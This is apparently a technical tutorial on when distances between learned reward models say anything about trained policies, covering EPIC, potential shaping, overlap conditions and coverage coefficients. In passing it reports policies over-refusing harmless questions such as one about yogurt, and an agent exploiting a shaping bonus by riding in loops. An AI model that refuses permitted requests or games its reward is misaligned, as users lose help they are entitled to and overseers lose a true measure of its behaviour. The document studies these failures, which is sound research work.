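# Overlap conditions for judging whether two learned reward models agree

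## Reward models, policies and the distribution behind a distance

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour. Developers build one when they can't write down a formula for what they want. They collect human judgements, fit a model that predicts those judgements, and then train another system, the policy, to behave in ways the model scores highly. Chat assistants get part of their training this way. To compare two reward models for the same job, researchers often use a distance, which is a single number averaged over some distribution of situations. But training pushes a policy towards high scores, and those scores may lie in situations that had little weight in the average.

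In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the T5 language model that differed only in random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preference data, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data of the same kind. For example, the 770-million-parameter models that judged summaries of Reddit posts averaged 69.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points.

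When the team used the reward models to select outputs and train a policy, disagreements appeared that had not shown up on the test set. Two reward models from different pretraining seeds, each picking the best of the same 16 candidate outputs, chose differently more than half the time. Some of these disagreements may be near-ties, so the scores are better evidence than the picks. Models from other pretraining seeds scored the chosen outputs significantly lower than models that shared the seed of the model that picked them. When the team trained a policy on one reward model by reinforcement learning, the reward models disagreed increasingly about how to rank the policy's outputs, most of all when the penalty for straying from the starting policy was weak.

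*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that policies trained with heavy weight on harmlessness began refusing harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while a held-out reward model gave them negative scores. The problem did not arise on a second dataset, where the prompts were harmful and refusing was the right response, so a comparison run only on prompts of that sort would have missed it.

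### States, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$, and the triple $(s,a,s')$ is called a transition. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each transition. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

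The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$R(s_0,a_0,s_1) + \gamma\,R(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3) + \cdots$$

The expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$ is $G_R(\pi)$. An optimal policy $\pi^*_R$ maximizes this return, and the regret of a policy $\pi$ is its shortfall from that maximum, $G_R(\pi^*_R) - G_R(\pi)$.

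The occupancy of a policy is the distribution of states and actions that it visits, discounted in the same way:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a \mid \pi)$$

The expected return of $\pi$ is the average reward under its occupancy $d_\pi$, divided by $1-\gamma$. Two reward functions that match wherever $d_\pi$ has weight therefore give $\pi$ the same return, even if they differ greatly elsewhere. If they differ only in a small region that $\pi$ visits often, their returns for $\pi$ can still be far apart.

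Text generation by a language model is usually modeled as a single-step episode, where the state is the prompt $x$ and the action is the whole response $y$. The return is then the score $r(x,y)$. The occupancy of a prompt and response is the probability of the prompt multiplied by the policy's probability of the response given that prompt.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Rewards can come from demonstrations, from stated goals or from preferences, as Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lay out. Language-model work leans on preferences. A labeller sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. The standard statistical model for such data, due to Bradley and Terry, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

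$$\Pr(y_2 \text{ beats } y_1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Labellers are expected to prefer the higher-scoring of two responses about 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, and about 88% of the time when they differ by 2. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training as logistic regression on score differences.

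Only differences enter the formula. Scores of 5 and 4 predict exactly what scores of −100 and −101 predict. More generally, one can add any constant $C(x)$ to every response to a prompt, a different constant for each prompt, and the fit to the data does not change at all. Eisenstein and colleagues ran into this when they combined several reward models, because a median or a minimum across models means nothing if each model has its own $C(x)$. They added a small penalty that pulled the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. (Labels on single responses, such as a toxicity rating, do not leave this freedom.)

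If one reward model gives a response a score of 5 and another gives it −100, the two may still agree on everything the labellers' data covers.

### Different numbers, same behaviour

The free constant is one instance of a wider problem. Multiply a reward function by any positive number and every return scales with it, so the best policy stays the best. A less obvious change also leaves the best policy alone. Pick any function $\Phi$ of the state, call it a potential, and set

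$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that it preserves optimal policies. Successive added terms cancel along a run, leaving only $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which actions cannot affect. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note that potential shaping also preserves the ordering of all policies by return.

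Suppose there are two states, A and B, and at each step the agent can stay where it is or move to the other state. The reward $R$ is 1 for a step that ends in B and 0 for a step that ends in A. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=10$.

| Transition | $R$ | $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ | $R'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A → B | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| B → B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B → A | 0 | −10 | −10 |

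The two reward columns encourage the same behaviour, although $R$ rewards the agent for being in B, while $R'$ gives the whole reward on arrival and nothing afterwards. Under both, an agent that starts in A, moves to B and stays there has a return of exactly 10, and an agent that shuttles back and forth has a return of about 5.3. The average absolute difference between the columns is nevertheless 5.

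The penalty for leaving B is essential. If we keep the bonus of 9 for arriving but drop the rest of the shaping column, shuttling earns about 53 against 19 for staying put, so shuttling becomes the best policy. An early attempt to teach an agent to ride a bicycle failed in the same way, when the agent received a bonus for progress towards the goal and learned to ride in loops. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any additive change that is not potential shaping can fail to preserve the optimal policy in some environment.

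The constant $C(x)$ from the language-model case is potential shaping with one step. The episode ends after the response, and the potential of an ended episode is zero, so the shaping term is $-\Phi(x)$.

In longer tasks, comparisons leave the same kind of gap and a second one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what unlimited comparisons could determine. If labellers compare complete runs and err as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, the data determine the reward up to shaping by a potential that has the same value at every starting state, and up to arbitrary changes on transitions that no run can reach. Perfectly consistent labellers would reveal less, because their choices only rank the runs, whereas the error rate of noisy labellers also shows how much the runs differ in reward, which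 fixes the scale. This requires people to err exactly as the formula assumes, which is a strong assumption, so it is safer to treat the scale as undetermined too.

### Pearson distance and EPIC

A sensible distance should therefore ignore scale and shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a two-stage distance of this kind, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

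The opening stage, canonicalisation, strips out the shaping. Choose a distribution $\mathcal{D}_S$ over states and a distribution $\mathcal{D}_A$ over actions. Draw $S$ and $S'$ independently from $\mathcal{D}_S$ and $A$ from $\mathcal{D}_A$, and define

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The term $-R(s,A,S')$ subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$. Raising $\Phi(s)$ lowers that average and the reward itself by the same amount, so $\Phi(s)$ cancels. The term in $s'$ cancels $\Phi(s')$ in the same way, and the last term removes any constant shift.

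Next comes the comparison. The Pearson distance between two random variables depends on their correlation $\rho$:

$$D_\rho(X,Y) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho(X,Y)}{2}}$$

It ignores positive scaling. It runs from 0 at perfect correlation, through about 0.71 at none, to 1 at perfect anticorrelation. The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between the two canonicalised rewards over transitions drawn from a coverage distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

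$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2) = D_\rho\big(C(R_1)(S,A,S'),\ C(R_2)(S,A,S')\big), \qquad (S,A,S') \sim \mathcal{D}$$

In the two-state example, with every distribution uniform, the raw columns $R$ and $R'$ have a Pearson distance of 0.38. After canonicalisation, both become −0.5 for transitions into A and 0.5 for transitions into B, so the EPIC distance is correctly zero.

A distribution enters this calculation twice. $\mathcal{D}_S$ and $\mathcal{D}_A$ set the averages inside the canonicalisation, so an oddity in the reward at a heavily weighted transition leaks into the canonicalised values of other transitions. $\mathcal{D}$ sets which transitions count in the correlation, and by how much. To see the second effect, compare $R$ with a reward $W$ that is identical except that it pays 5 for moving from B back to A. Under $W$ the best policy shuttles, and from A it has a regret of about 4.7 under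 $R$, out of a possible 10. With a uniform $\mathcal{D}$ the EPIC distance between $R$ and $W$ is about 0.60. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only transitions out of A, the distance is exactly zero. (The toy exaggerates, since two points can only correlate perfectly one way or the other, but the mechanism is general.)

The common interpretation of an EPIC distance of 0, that "the two rewards induce the same optimal policies" (*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 2026), is correct provided that $\mathcal{D}$ gives weight to every transition. That study, which tracks rewards over rounds of automated redesign, computes its distances over transitions from a competent policy, so a distance of 0 there would not show whether the rewards agree on transitions that a competent policy never makes.

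Cruder measures also depend on the distribution they are computed over. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) looked at whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how good a policy it trains. Accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set was a much better predictor than accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark, which correlated negatively with policy quality.

### Comparing rewards without training a policy

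Reward models can also be compared without a distance, by training a policy on each one and observing its behavior. Gleave and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on this. Training the policies takes a lot of compute. A good reward model can look bad because the training run failed. A bad reward model can also look good. Suppose the user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The trained agent goes to A, so the reward model appears correct. If the agent can't reach A at deployment, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

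*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives an example of failed training. It moved a ground-truth reward's scores for different outputs closer together without changing their order. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate by construction, but it trained worse policies than less accurate reward models did. Shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged, also alters how efficiently an agent learns.

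However, a distance that ignores everything about training cannot predict how training will go. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, closeness to the reference reward had almost no correlation with benchmark score (−0.08 on one suite of tasks and +0.08 on the other). EPIC instead bounds the regret of optimal policies, provided that $\mathcal{D}$ covers the transitions those policies produce. Its successors DARD and STARC change the canonicalisation or the comparison, but still need a distribution.

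### Positivity

Statisticians who study medical treatments have long known about the coverage problem. Suppose a registry lists patients who did and did not receive a drug, and nobody over 80 received it. The registry can support an estimate of the drug's effect in younger patients, but not in those over 80, because it has no treated patients that old to compare with untreated ones. Any estimate for the over-80s is an extrapolation from younger patients.

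The condition that fails here is positivity, also known as overlap. For a treatment $A$ and patient characteristics $L$, the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) states it as

$$\Pr[A=a \mid L=l] > 0 \quad \text{for all } l \text{ with } \Pr[L=l] \neq 0 \text{ in the population of interest}$$

Overlap is needed only for the patients the question covers, so if the question excludes people over 80, the data need not include treated patients over 80. The Oxford notes *Chapter 9 Causal assumptions* also give a stricter version, in which the probability of treatment must stay above some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ and below $1-\varepsilon$. Estimates often need this to limit their variance, because when a group has a tiny chance of treatment, its few treated patients must represent the whole group.

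Real registries have both kinds of gap. Gruber, Phillips and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and improving real-world evidence with Targeted Learning*, re-examined data on 225 Japanese women pregnant with twins, some of whom had received a drug to halt early labour. No woman aged 16 to 20 or 46 to 50 had received it, so the effect was not identifiable with those age bands. Wider bands would fix that, if doctors thought it reasonable to pool the ages. Olarte Parra, Waernbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Trial emulation and survival analysis for disease incidence registers*, found very little overlap among patients over 75. Only 4 of the 1,214 Swedish patients who had a kidney transplant without prior dialysis were over 75, compared with 7,108 of the 28,312 who started on dialysis. They narrowed the target population, and so the question, to patients aged 75 or under.

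For a reward distance, the population of interest is the occupancy of the target policy, the policy whose behaviour the comparison is meant to inform us about. The data source is the coverage distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Positivity requires $\mathcal{D}$ to give some weight to every state and action that the target policy visits. The parallel is not exact, because no hospital can observe how an untreated patient would have fared under treatment, whereas a reward model will return a score for any input. Someone who knows which states the policy visits can add them to $\mathcal{D}$ and recompute the distance.

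## What has to overlap with what

We can only add a policy's states to $\mathcal{D}$ if we know which policy it is, so a comparison of reward models starts with a written claim that names the policies, the environment they run in and the quantity being compared, usually a mean score or a regret. The claim has to be specific enough to check, such as "the assistant's mean score on this month's prompts differs by less than 0.1 between the two models", rather than "these two reward models agree".

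The claim has to specify the environment because the same policy can visit different transitions in different environments. In the two-state example, the reward $W$ matches $R$ except that it gives 5 for moving from B back to A. If every move succeeds, an agent that goes to B and stays there never makes that transition, so its return is the same under both rewards. If one attempt in ten to stay in B fails and moves the agent to A, the same policy's returns under $R$ and $W$ differ by about 4.1.

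Different claims require $\mathcal{D}$ to cover different policies:

| Claim | Policies that $\mathcal{D}$ must cover |
|---|---|
| A policy has nearly the same mean score under both models | That policy |
| Both models put two named policies in the same order | Both named policies |
| The best policy for one model has low regret under the other | The best policy for each model |
| The models are interchangeable for whatever anyone trains later | Every policy that could result |

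People tend to read the last claim into a bare distance, and it is by far the most demanding.

### From a distance to a gap in mean score

Write $\Delta(s,a) = R_1(s,a) - R_2(s,a)$ for the difference between two reward models. (If the rewards also depend on the next state, read "transition" for "pair" throughout.) The gap in the policy's mean score is the average of $\Delta$ under the policy's occupancy $d_\pi$, but a distance averages over $\mathcal{D}$. To get from one average to the other, multiply and divide by $\mathcal{D}(s,a)$:

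$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\Delta] = \sum_{s,a} \mathcal{D}(s,a)\,\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mathcal{D}(s,a)}\,\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[w\,\Delta], \qquad w(s,a) = \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mathcal{D}(s,a)}$$

This is a change of measure, where the density ratio $w$ is how often the policy visits a pair relative to how often the pair appears in $\mathcal{D}$. It works only if $\mathcal{D}$ gives some weight to every pair the policy visits. Where $\mathcal{D}$ gives no weight, the ratio divides by zero and the right-hand side omits those pairs.

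Two bounds follow. For the first, replace $w$ everywhere by its largest value, the overlap constant $K$:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\Delta]\big| \le K\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[|\Delta|\big], \qquad K = \max_{s,a} w(s,a)$$

The second uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\Delta]\big| \le C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\Delta^2]}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[w^2]}$$

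$C$ is called the chi-squared coverage coefficient because $C^2$ is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of $d_\pi$ from $\mathcal{D}$. It is the square root of the average density ratio over the pairs that the policy visits, so it cannot exceed $\sqrt{K}$. Both coefficients equal 1 when $\mathcal{D}$ matches the policy's occupancy and are larger otherwise. Dividing either bound by $1-\gamma$ gives a bound on the gap in return over a long task.

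The bounds hold for both raw scores and scores with offset and scale removed, but with raw scores a harmless constant offset counts towards the gap.

### A rare action

Suppose two reward models give the same scores except at one pair $x$, where they differ by 1. The probability of $x$ is 0.0001 under $\mathcal{D}$. Training has raised it to 0.5 under the policy, which otherwise behaves as $\mathcal{D}$ does. The density ratio at $x$ is $0.5/0.0001 = 5{,}000$.

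| Measure of difference | Value under $\mathcal{D}$ | Coefficient | Bound on the gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | 0.0001 | $K = 5{,}000$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Root-mean-square difference | 0.01 | $C \approx 50$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The policy's mean score shifts by 0.5 depending on which model scores it, even though a mean difference of 0.0001 looks like near-perfect agreement. Both bounds are tight here, so a smaller coefficient would not hold in general.

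If $\mathcal{D}$ gives $x$ no weight at all, both measures of difference are exactly zero and the gap is still 0.5. No finite multiple of zero equals 0.5, which is why $K$ is infinite in this case. In a sample the two situations look much alike, since 1,000 draws from the original $\mathcal{D}$ would miss $x$ entirely about 90% of the time. (Zero weight is a structural violation of overlap; a missing or nearly missing pair with positive weight is a practical one.)

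### Worst-case and average-case coverage

A single poorly covered pair determines $K$, however rarely the policy visits it. Suppose the policy matches $\mathcal{D}$ except that, once in a thousand times, it does something that appears in $\mathcal{D}$ once in ten million times. Then $K$ is 10,000 but $C$ is about 3.3. If the models differ by 0.1 everywhere, the true gap cannot exceed 0.1, but the first bound allows a gap of 1,000 and the second a gap of 0.33.

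$K$ can be infinite even when coverage is decent. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, point out that Gaussian distributions make bounded density ratios very hard to satisfy. For two bell curves of the same width whose centres are one standard deviation apart, the ratio of their heights grows without limit in one tail, so $K$ is infinite, while $C$ is about 1.65.

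The $K$ bound can also be the tighter one. Suppose the policy visits half of $\mathcal{D}$'s pairs twice as often as $\mathcal{D}$ does and never visits the rest, so that $K = 2$ and $C \approx 1.41$. If the models differ by 1 on a part of the visited half that has probability 0.0001 under $\mathcal{D}$, and agree elsewhere, the gap is 0.0002. The $K$ bound gives exactly 0.0002, while the $C$ bound gives 0.014. Anyone who can compute both bounds can use the smaller one.

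Using the reward model more cleverly cannot remove the dependence on coverage either. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study algorithms that use an imperfect reward model to choose a language model's response. They measure coverage by the average density ratio under a comparator policy, which is $C^2$ in the notation here, and the reward model's error by its root mean square $\varepsilon$ under the starting policy. For any such algorithm and any achievable $C$ of at least 4, they construct a case in which the comparator's coverage coefficient is at most $C$ and the algorithm falls short of the comparator by at least $C\varepsilon/4$.

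### From mean scores to regret

Regret involves two policies. Let $\pi_1$ be optimal for $R_1$ and $\pi_2$ optimal for $R_2$, and suppose each policy's return differs by at most $e$ between the models. The regret under $R_1$ of deploying $\pi_2$ is then

$$G_{R_1}(\pi_1) - G_{R_1}(\pi_2) \;\le\; \big(G_{R_2}(\pi_1) + e\big) - \big(G_{R_2}(\pi_2) - e\big) \;\le\; 2e$$

The first step replaces $R_1$ with $R_2$, which adds $e$ to the bound for each policy. The second step holds because $\pi_2$ is the best policy under $R_2$, so $G_{R_2}(\pi_1) - G_{R_2}(\pi_2)$ cannot be positive. If training stopped early and left $\pi_2$ short of the best return by $\delta$, the bound becomes $2e + \delta$.

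The comparison data needs to cover $\pi_1$, which is easy to forget because nobody plans to deploy it. Suppose a task has two actions. $R_1$ gives 1 to the first and 10 to the second, while $R_2$ gives 1 to the first and 0 to the second. The policy trained on $R_2$ always takes the first action. The two models agree on that action, but the policy's regret under $R_1$ is 9 because $R_2$ gives the second action too low a reward. Data from the deployed policy alone can't reveal this regret, since it never includes the second action.

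The same argument works for any two specified policies, optimal or not. If the two models' returns differ by at most $e$ on each policy, and one policy's return is higher under $R_2$ by more than $2e$, then its return is also higher under $R_1$. A team that only wants to know whether a new assistant beats the old one can therefore cover those two policies and ignore optimal ones.

### The EPIC regret bound

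Gleave and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for the EPIC distance. It applies to finite sets of states and actions. Suppose there is a finite $K$ such that, at every time step, neither optimal policy makes any transition more than $K$ times as often as $\mathcal{D}$ does. Then

$$G_{R_1}(\pi_1) - G_{R_1}(\pi_2) \;\le\; \frac{16K}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)$$

where $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$ is the root-mean-square reward under $\mathcal{D}$.

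The 16 is a product of three factors. Two policies contribute a 2, as above. Another 2 appears because the EPIC distance is half the root-mean-square difference between the canonicalised rewards once each has unit size. The last factor is 4, because canonicalisation can make a reward up to four times as large and the proof has to undo that. (The proof also treats $\mathcal{D}$ as drawing the state, action and next state independently, from the distributions used for canonicalisation. A uniform $\mathcal{D}$ does this, but transitions recorded from a real policy generally don't.)

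The theorem's $K$ is stricter than the one defined earlier because it must hold at each time step separately. For example, an agent with a fixed starting state is certain to be in that state at step 0, even if it spends only a tenth of its discounted time there. The proof would work equally well with the discounted occupancy.

With a uniform $\mathcal{D}$, $K$ is at most $|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|$, the number of possible transitions. This is no exotic worst case. An agent with a fixed start, a deterministic policy and a deterministic environment reaches it on the first step. For 100 states, 4 actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, $K$ can be 40,000, and the bound is

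$$\frac{16 \times 40{,}000}{0.1}\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2\,D_{\text{EPIC}} = 6{,}400{,}000\;\lVert R_1\rVert_2\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

The EPIC distance would have to be about $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ for the bound to fall to $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$, roughly one step's worth of reward. That corresponds to a correlation within about $5 \times 10^{-14}$ of 1, which single-precision arithmetic cannot distinguish from 1. If every reward is +1 or −1, no policy's regret can exceed 20, and the theorem improves on that limit only for distances below about $3 \times 10^{-6}$.

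Distances computed in practice are much larger than this. In a maze task with continuous positions, Gleave and colleagues computed a distance of 0.00006 between the true reward and itself, which should be exactly zero. That numerical error is nearly 400 times the distance required in the example. A reward learned from preference comparisons had a distance of 0.069 from the true reward, yet the policy trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Their average returns were −5.57 and −5.19, compared with about −31 for the worst learned reward. So a reward can be usable even when its distance is far too large for the theorem to certify it.

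A large reward distance also does not imply high regret. Gleave and colleagues note that no reward distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. For example, if the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, every policy has the same return, so regret is always zero.

The theorem is more useful as a guide to choosing $\mathcal{D}$. For any finite $K$, regret goes to zero as the distance does. $\mathcal{D}$ should give weight to every transition that either optimal policy might make, and weight on impossible transitions only raises $K$. In continuous spaces $K$ is often infinite, because an optimal policy may follow a thin path to which a smooth $\mathcal{D}$ assigns zero probability. For these cases, Gleave and colleagues assume that rewards change gradually from one point to the next, so that agreement near the path is evidence about the path itself. They replace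 $K$ with a measure of how far probability has to move to turn $\mathcal{D}$ into the policy's distribution.

### Concentrability: one policy or every policy

The same problem arises in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm has to find a good policy from a fixed dataset and so depends on what the dataset covers. Researchers in this field call $K$ a concentrability coefficient. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) defines the single-policy version as the largest ratio between the optimal policy's occupancy and the data distribution. (The paper writes it as $C^*$, but it corresponds to $K$ here, not $C$.) The coefficient is 1 if the data come from the optimal policy, and at most $1/\mu_{\min}$ if the data give every pair a probability of at least $\mu_{\min}$.

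*Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a root-mean-square counterpart of $C$ to measure how well a dataset covers a single policy.

Much of the earlier theory made an all-policy assumption, a single bound on the ratio for every possible policy. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe such uniform coverage as often unrealistic, because nobody can change data already collected, and often unnecessary, because the goal may be one good policy. The single-policy coefficient is enough to set the price in data. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in a problem with $S$ states, an algorithm needs about

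$$\frac{S\,K}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, and Chi and colleagues give a matching lower limit for any algorithm. Doubling $K$ doubles the bill. If $K$ is infinite, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data.

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) shows that single-policy coverage is a strictly weaker assumption than all-policy coverage in one-step problems such as answering a prompt. When there are finitely many prompts and responses, the paper's all-policy coefficient depends on the rarest prompt-response pair in the data. In the rare-action example, if there is only one prompt and $x$ is the rarest response, a policy that always chose $x$ would have a $K$ of 10,000.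 An all-policy claim has to allow for that policy even if nobody would train it.

Between one policy and every policy lies a class of candidates, such as the policies that a given training method could produce. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, describes a quantity called coverability, the smallest $K$ that any single distribution can achieve for the whole class. For distributions over pairs at a given time step, it has a simple form:

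$$\sum_{s,a}\ \max_{\pi \in \Pi}\ d_\pi(s,a)$$

For two policies the sum is at most 2, so a suitable $\mathcal{D}$, such as a mixture of the two, can cover both well in a regret claim. For all policies over 10 possible responses to one prompt, the sum is 10. For all policies over 100-token responses, it is the number of such responses, which is enormous. So for a language model, a claim about every policy is infeasible without some restriction on the policy class or on how the two reward models can differ.

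An offline learning algorithm can lower its value estimates for actions with little data, which steers its policy away from poorly covered regions. A reward comparison lacks this advantage. If a reward model overrates something in those regions, ordinary training on it steers the policy towards them, unless the developer penalises the policy for straying from the data.

### A one-sided requirement

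$\mathcal{D}$ has to cover every pair the policy can produce. It can also include pairs the policy never produces, because their density ratio is zero and they contribute nothing to the gap.

If $\mathcal{D}$ puts 90% of its probability on pairs that the policy never visits, only 10% remains for the pairs it does visit, so $K$ is at least 10. Disagreement on the unvisited pairs also increases the distance, so two models can look far apart even when the policy gets the same score under both.

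Causal inference also has a one-sided case. Estimating a drug's average effect on a whole population requires both treated and untreated patients of every kind. Estimating its effect on the treated, meaning how much it changed outcomes for those who took it, requires untreated counterparts for every treated patient, but not the reverse. D'Amour and colleagues express this with the propensity score, the probability of treatment given a patient's characteristics. For the population effect, the stricter form of positivity requires this score to stay between some $\eta > 0$ and $1-\eta$. For the effect on the treated, only the upper limit is needed.

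The upper limit converts directly into a limit on $K$. Pool equal numbers of draws from the policy and from $\mathcal{D}$, and call the policy's draws "treated". The propensity score of a pair is then the chance that a draw of that pair came from the policy:

$$p(s,a) = \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_\pi(s,a) + \mathcal{D}(s,a)}, \qquad w(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a)}{1-p(s,a)}$$

If the score never exceeds $1-\eta$, then $K$ is at most $(1-\eta)/\eta$. For example, a maximum score of 0.9 means $K$ is at most 9. In the rare-action example, the score at $x$ is 0.9998, so someone who saw $x$ drawn could be almost sure the policy produced it.

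### Sampling the policy

Reward models, unlike a patient registry, can give an answer for any input, so anyone who can run the target policy can sample from it, score each sample with both models and average the differences. $\mathcal{D}$ is then the policy's own distribution, and $K$ and $C$ are both 1. The average difference estimates the gap directly, so no bound is needed. In the rare-action example, 100 samples from the policy would include $x$ about 50 times and give an estimated gap of 0.5, give or take about 0.05. The same number of samples from the original $\mathcal{D}$ would almost certainly show no difference.

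This ensures evaluation overlap, the overlap between $\mathcal{D}$ and the target policy, for any policy that someone can run in the right environment. A claim about regret requires samples from both policies.

Often one of the policies doesn't exist yet. A team may be comparing reward models to decide which one to use for an expensive training run. Gleave and colleagues add that optimal policies are often intractable to compute, and that the deployment environment may be unknown at the time of comparison. Training also changes the policy, so samples from an earlier checkpoint may not cover behavior the policy has learned since.

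In other cases the policy exists but is too dangerous to run just to find out which states it reaches, as with an untested controller on a power grid. A simulator or sandbox helps to the extent that it leads the policy to the same states as the real system would. In all these cases the analyst has to guess which states the policy will reach, so the density ratio matters again.

### Training overlap

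The second requirement is training overlap, which is the overlap between a reward model's training data and the inputs it later scores. It is needed even when evaluation overlap is perfect, because two reward models can agree on every sample from a policy and both be wrong if neither was trained on similar inputs.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse this for language models. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The reward model learns from a training distribution $D_{\text{train}}$. Its prompts come from $\rho_{\text{label}}$, the distribution that labellers saw, and its responses come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the policy or blend of policies that answered those prompts. The trained policy $\pi_\theta$ then meets prompts from a deployment distribution $\rho$ and writes its own responses. Let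 $r^*$ be the reward that the developers really want and $\hat r$ the learned one, both between 0 and 1. The reward-shift lemma of Tang and colleagues is

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\hat r - r^*]\big| \;\le\; C(\theta)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}$$

This is the same Cauchy–Schwarz bound as before, with $r^*$ in place of the second model and the training distribution in place of $\mathcal{D}$. It assumes that the training distribution gives nonzero probability to everything the policy can produce, and that $C(\theta)$ is finite. If the reward model's root-mean-square error in training is 0.1 and $C(\theta)$ is 3, the policy's mean reward could be off by up to 0.3. With the same error, the bound reaches 1 when $C(\theta)$ is 10, which is uninformative because both rewards lie between 0 and 1.

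The algebra may be identical, but the problem is much harder in practice because the right-hand side contains $r^*$, which nobody can query. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the error on the training distribution is typically not observable from preference labels. Sampling the policy doesn't fix this either. New responses come without human judgements, so training overlap requires more labels, whereas evaluation overlap requires only computing time.

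Tang and colleagues also bound the coefficient by a product of two factors, $C(\theta) \le C_{\text{prompt}} \times C_{\text{pol}}(\theta)$. The first is the root mean square of $\rho/\rho_{\text{label}}$, which measures how far deployment prompts have shifted from labelled ones. The second measures how far the policy's responses have shifted from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on the labelled prompt where that shift is largest. If coding questions make up 10% of labelled prompts and half of deployment prompts, with no shift within the coding or non-coding questions, $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is about 1.7. If the policy also favours a rare response on some coding question, as in the earlier example, $C_{\text{pol}}$ is about 50 and the product is about 83.

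The split is useful for diagnosis because prompts shift when users change, which may have nothing to do with training, while responses shift because optimisation moves the policy. But the product can be far larger than the true $C(\theta)$, because a single prompt can determine the second part. Suppose prompts don't shift, and the policy's coefficient is 50 on one prompt in a thousand and 1 on the rest. The true $C(\theta)$ is then about 1.9, while the product is 50.

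Collecting more preference labels of the existing kind can lower the reward model's error on its training distribution, and labelling responses closer to what the policy now writes can lower $C(\theta)$. Tang and colleagues do not derive a rule for dividing a labelling budget between the two, but in the rare-action case the second looks like the better use of it. At a rate of one in 10,000, another 10,000 responses from the old distribution would be expected to include $x$ once, while 100 from the policy would include it about 50 times.

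## Where overlap fails: impossible states, rare states and high dimensions

The rare response $x$ has some chance of appearing each time, so collecting more responses can eventually turn it up. If that chance were zero, no number of extra responses would help. So before collecting data, it is worth checking whether the overlap that a claim requires is possible.

### Impossible or merely unseen

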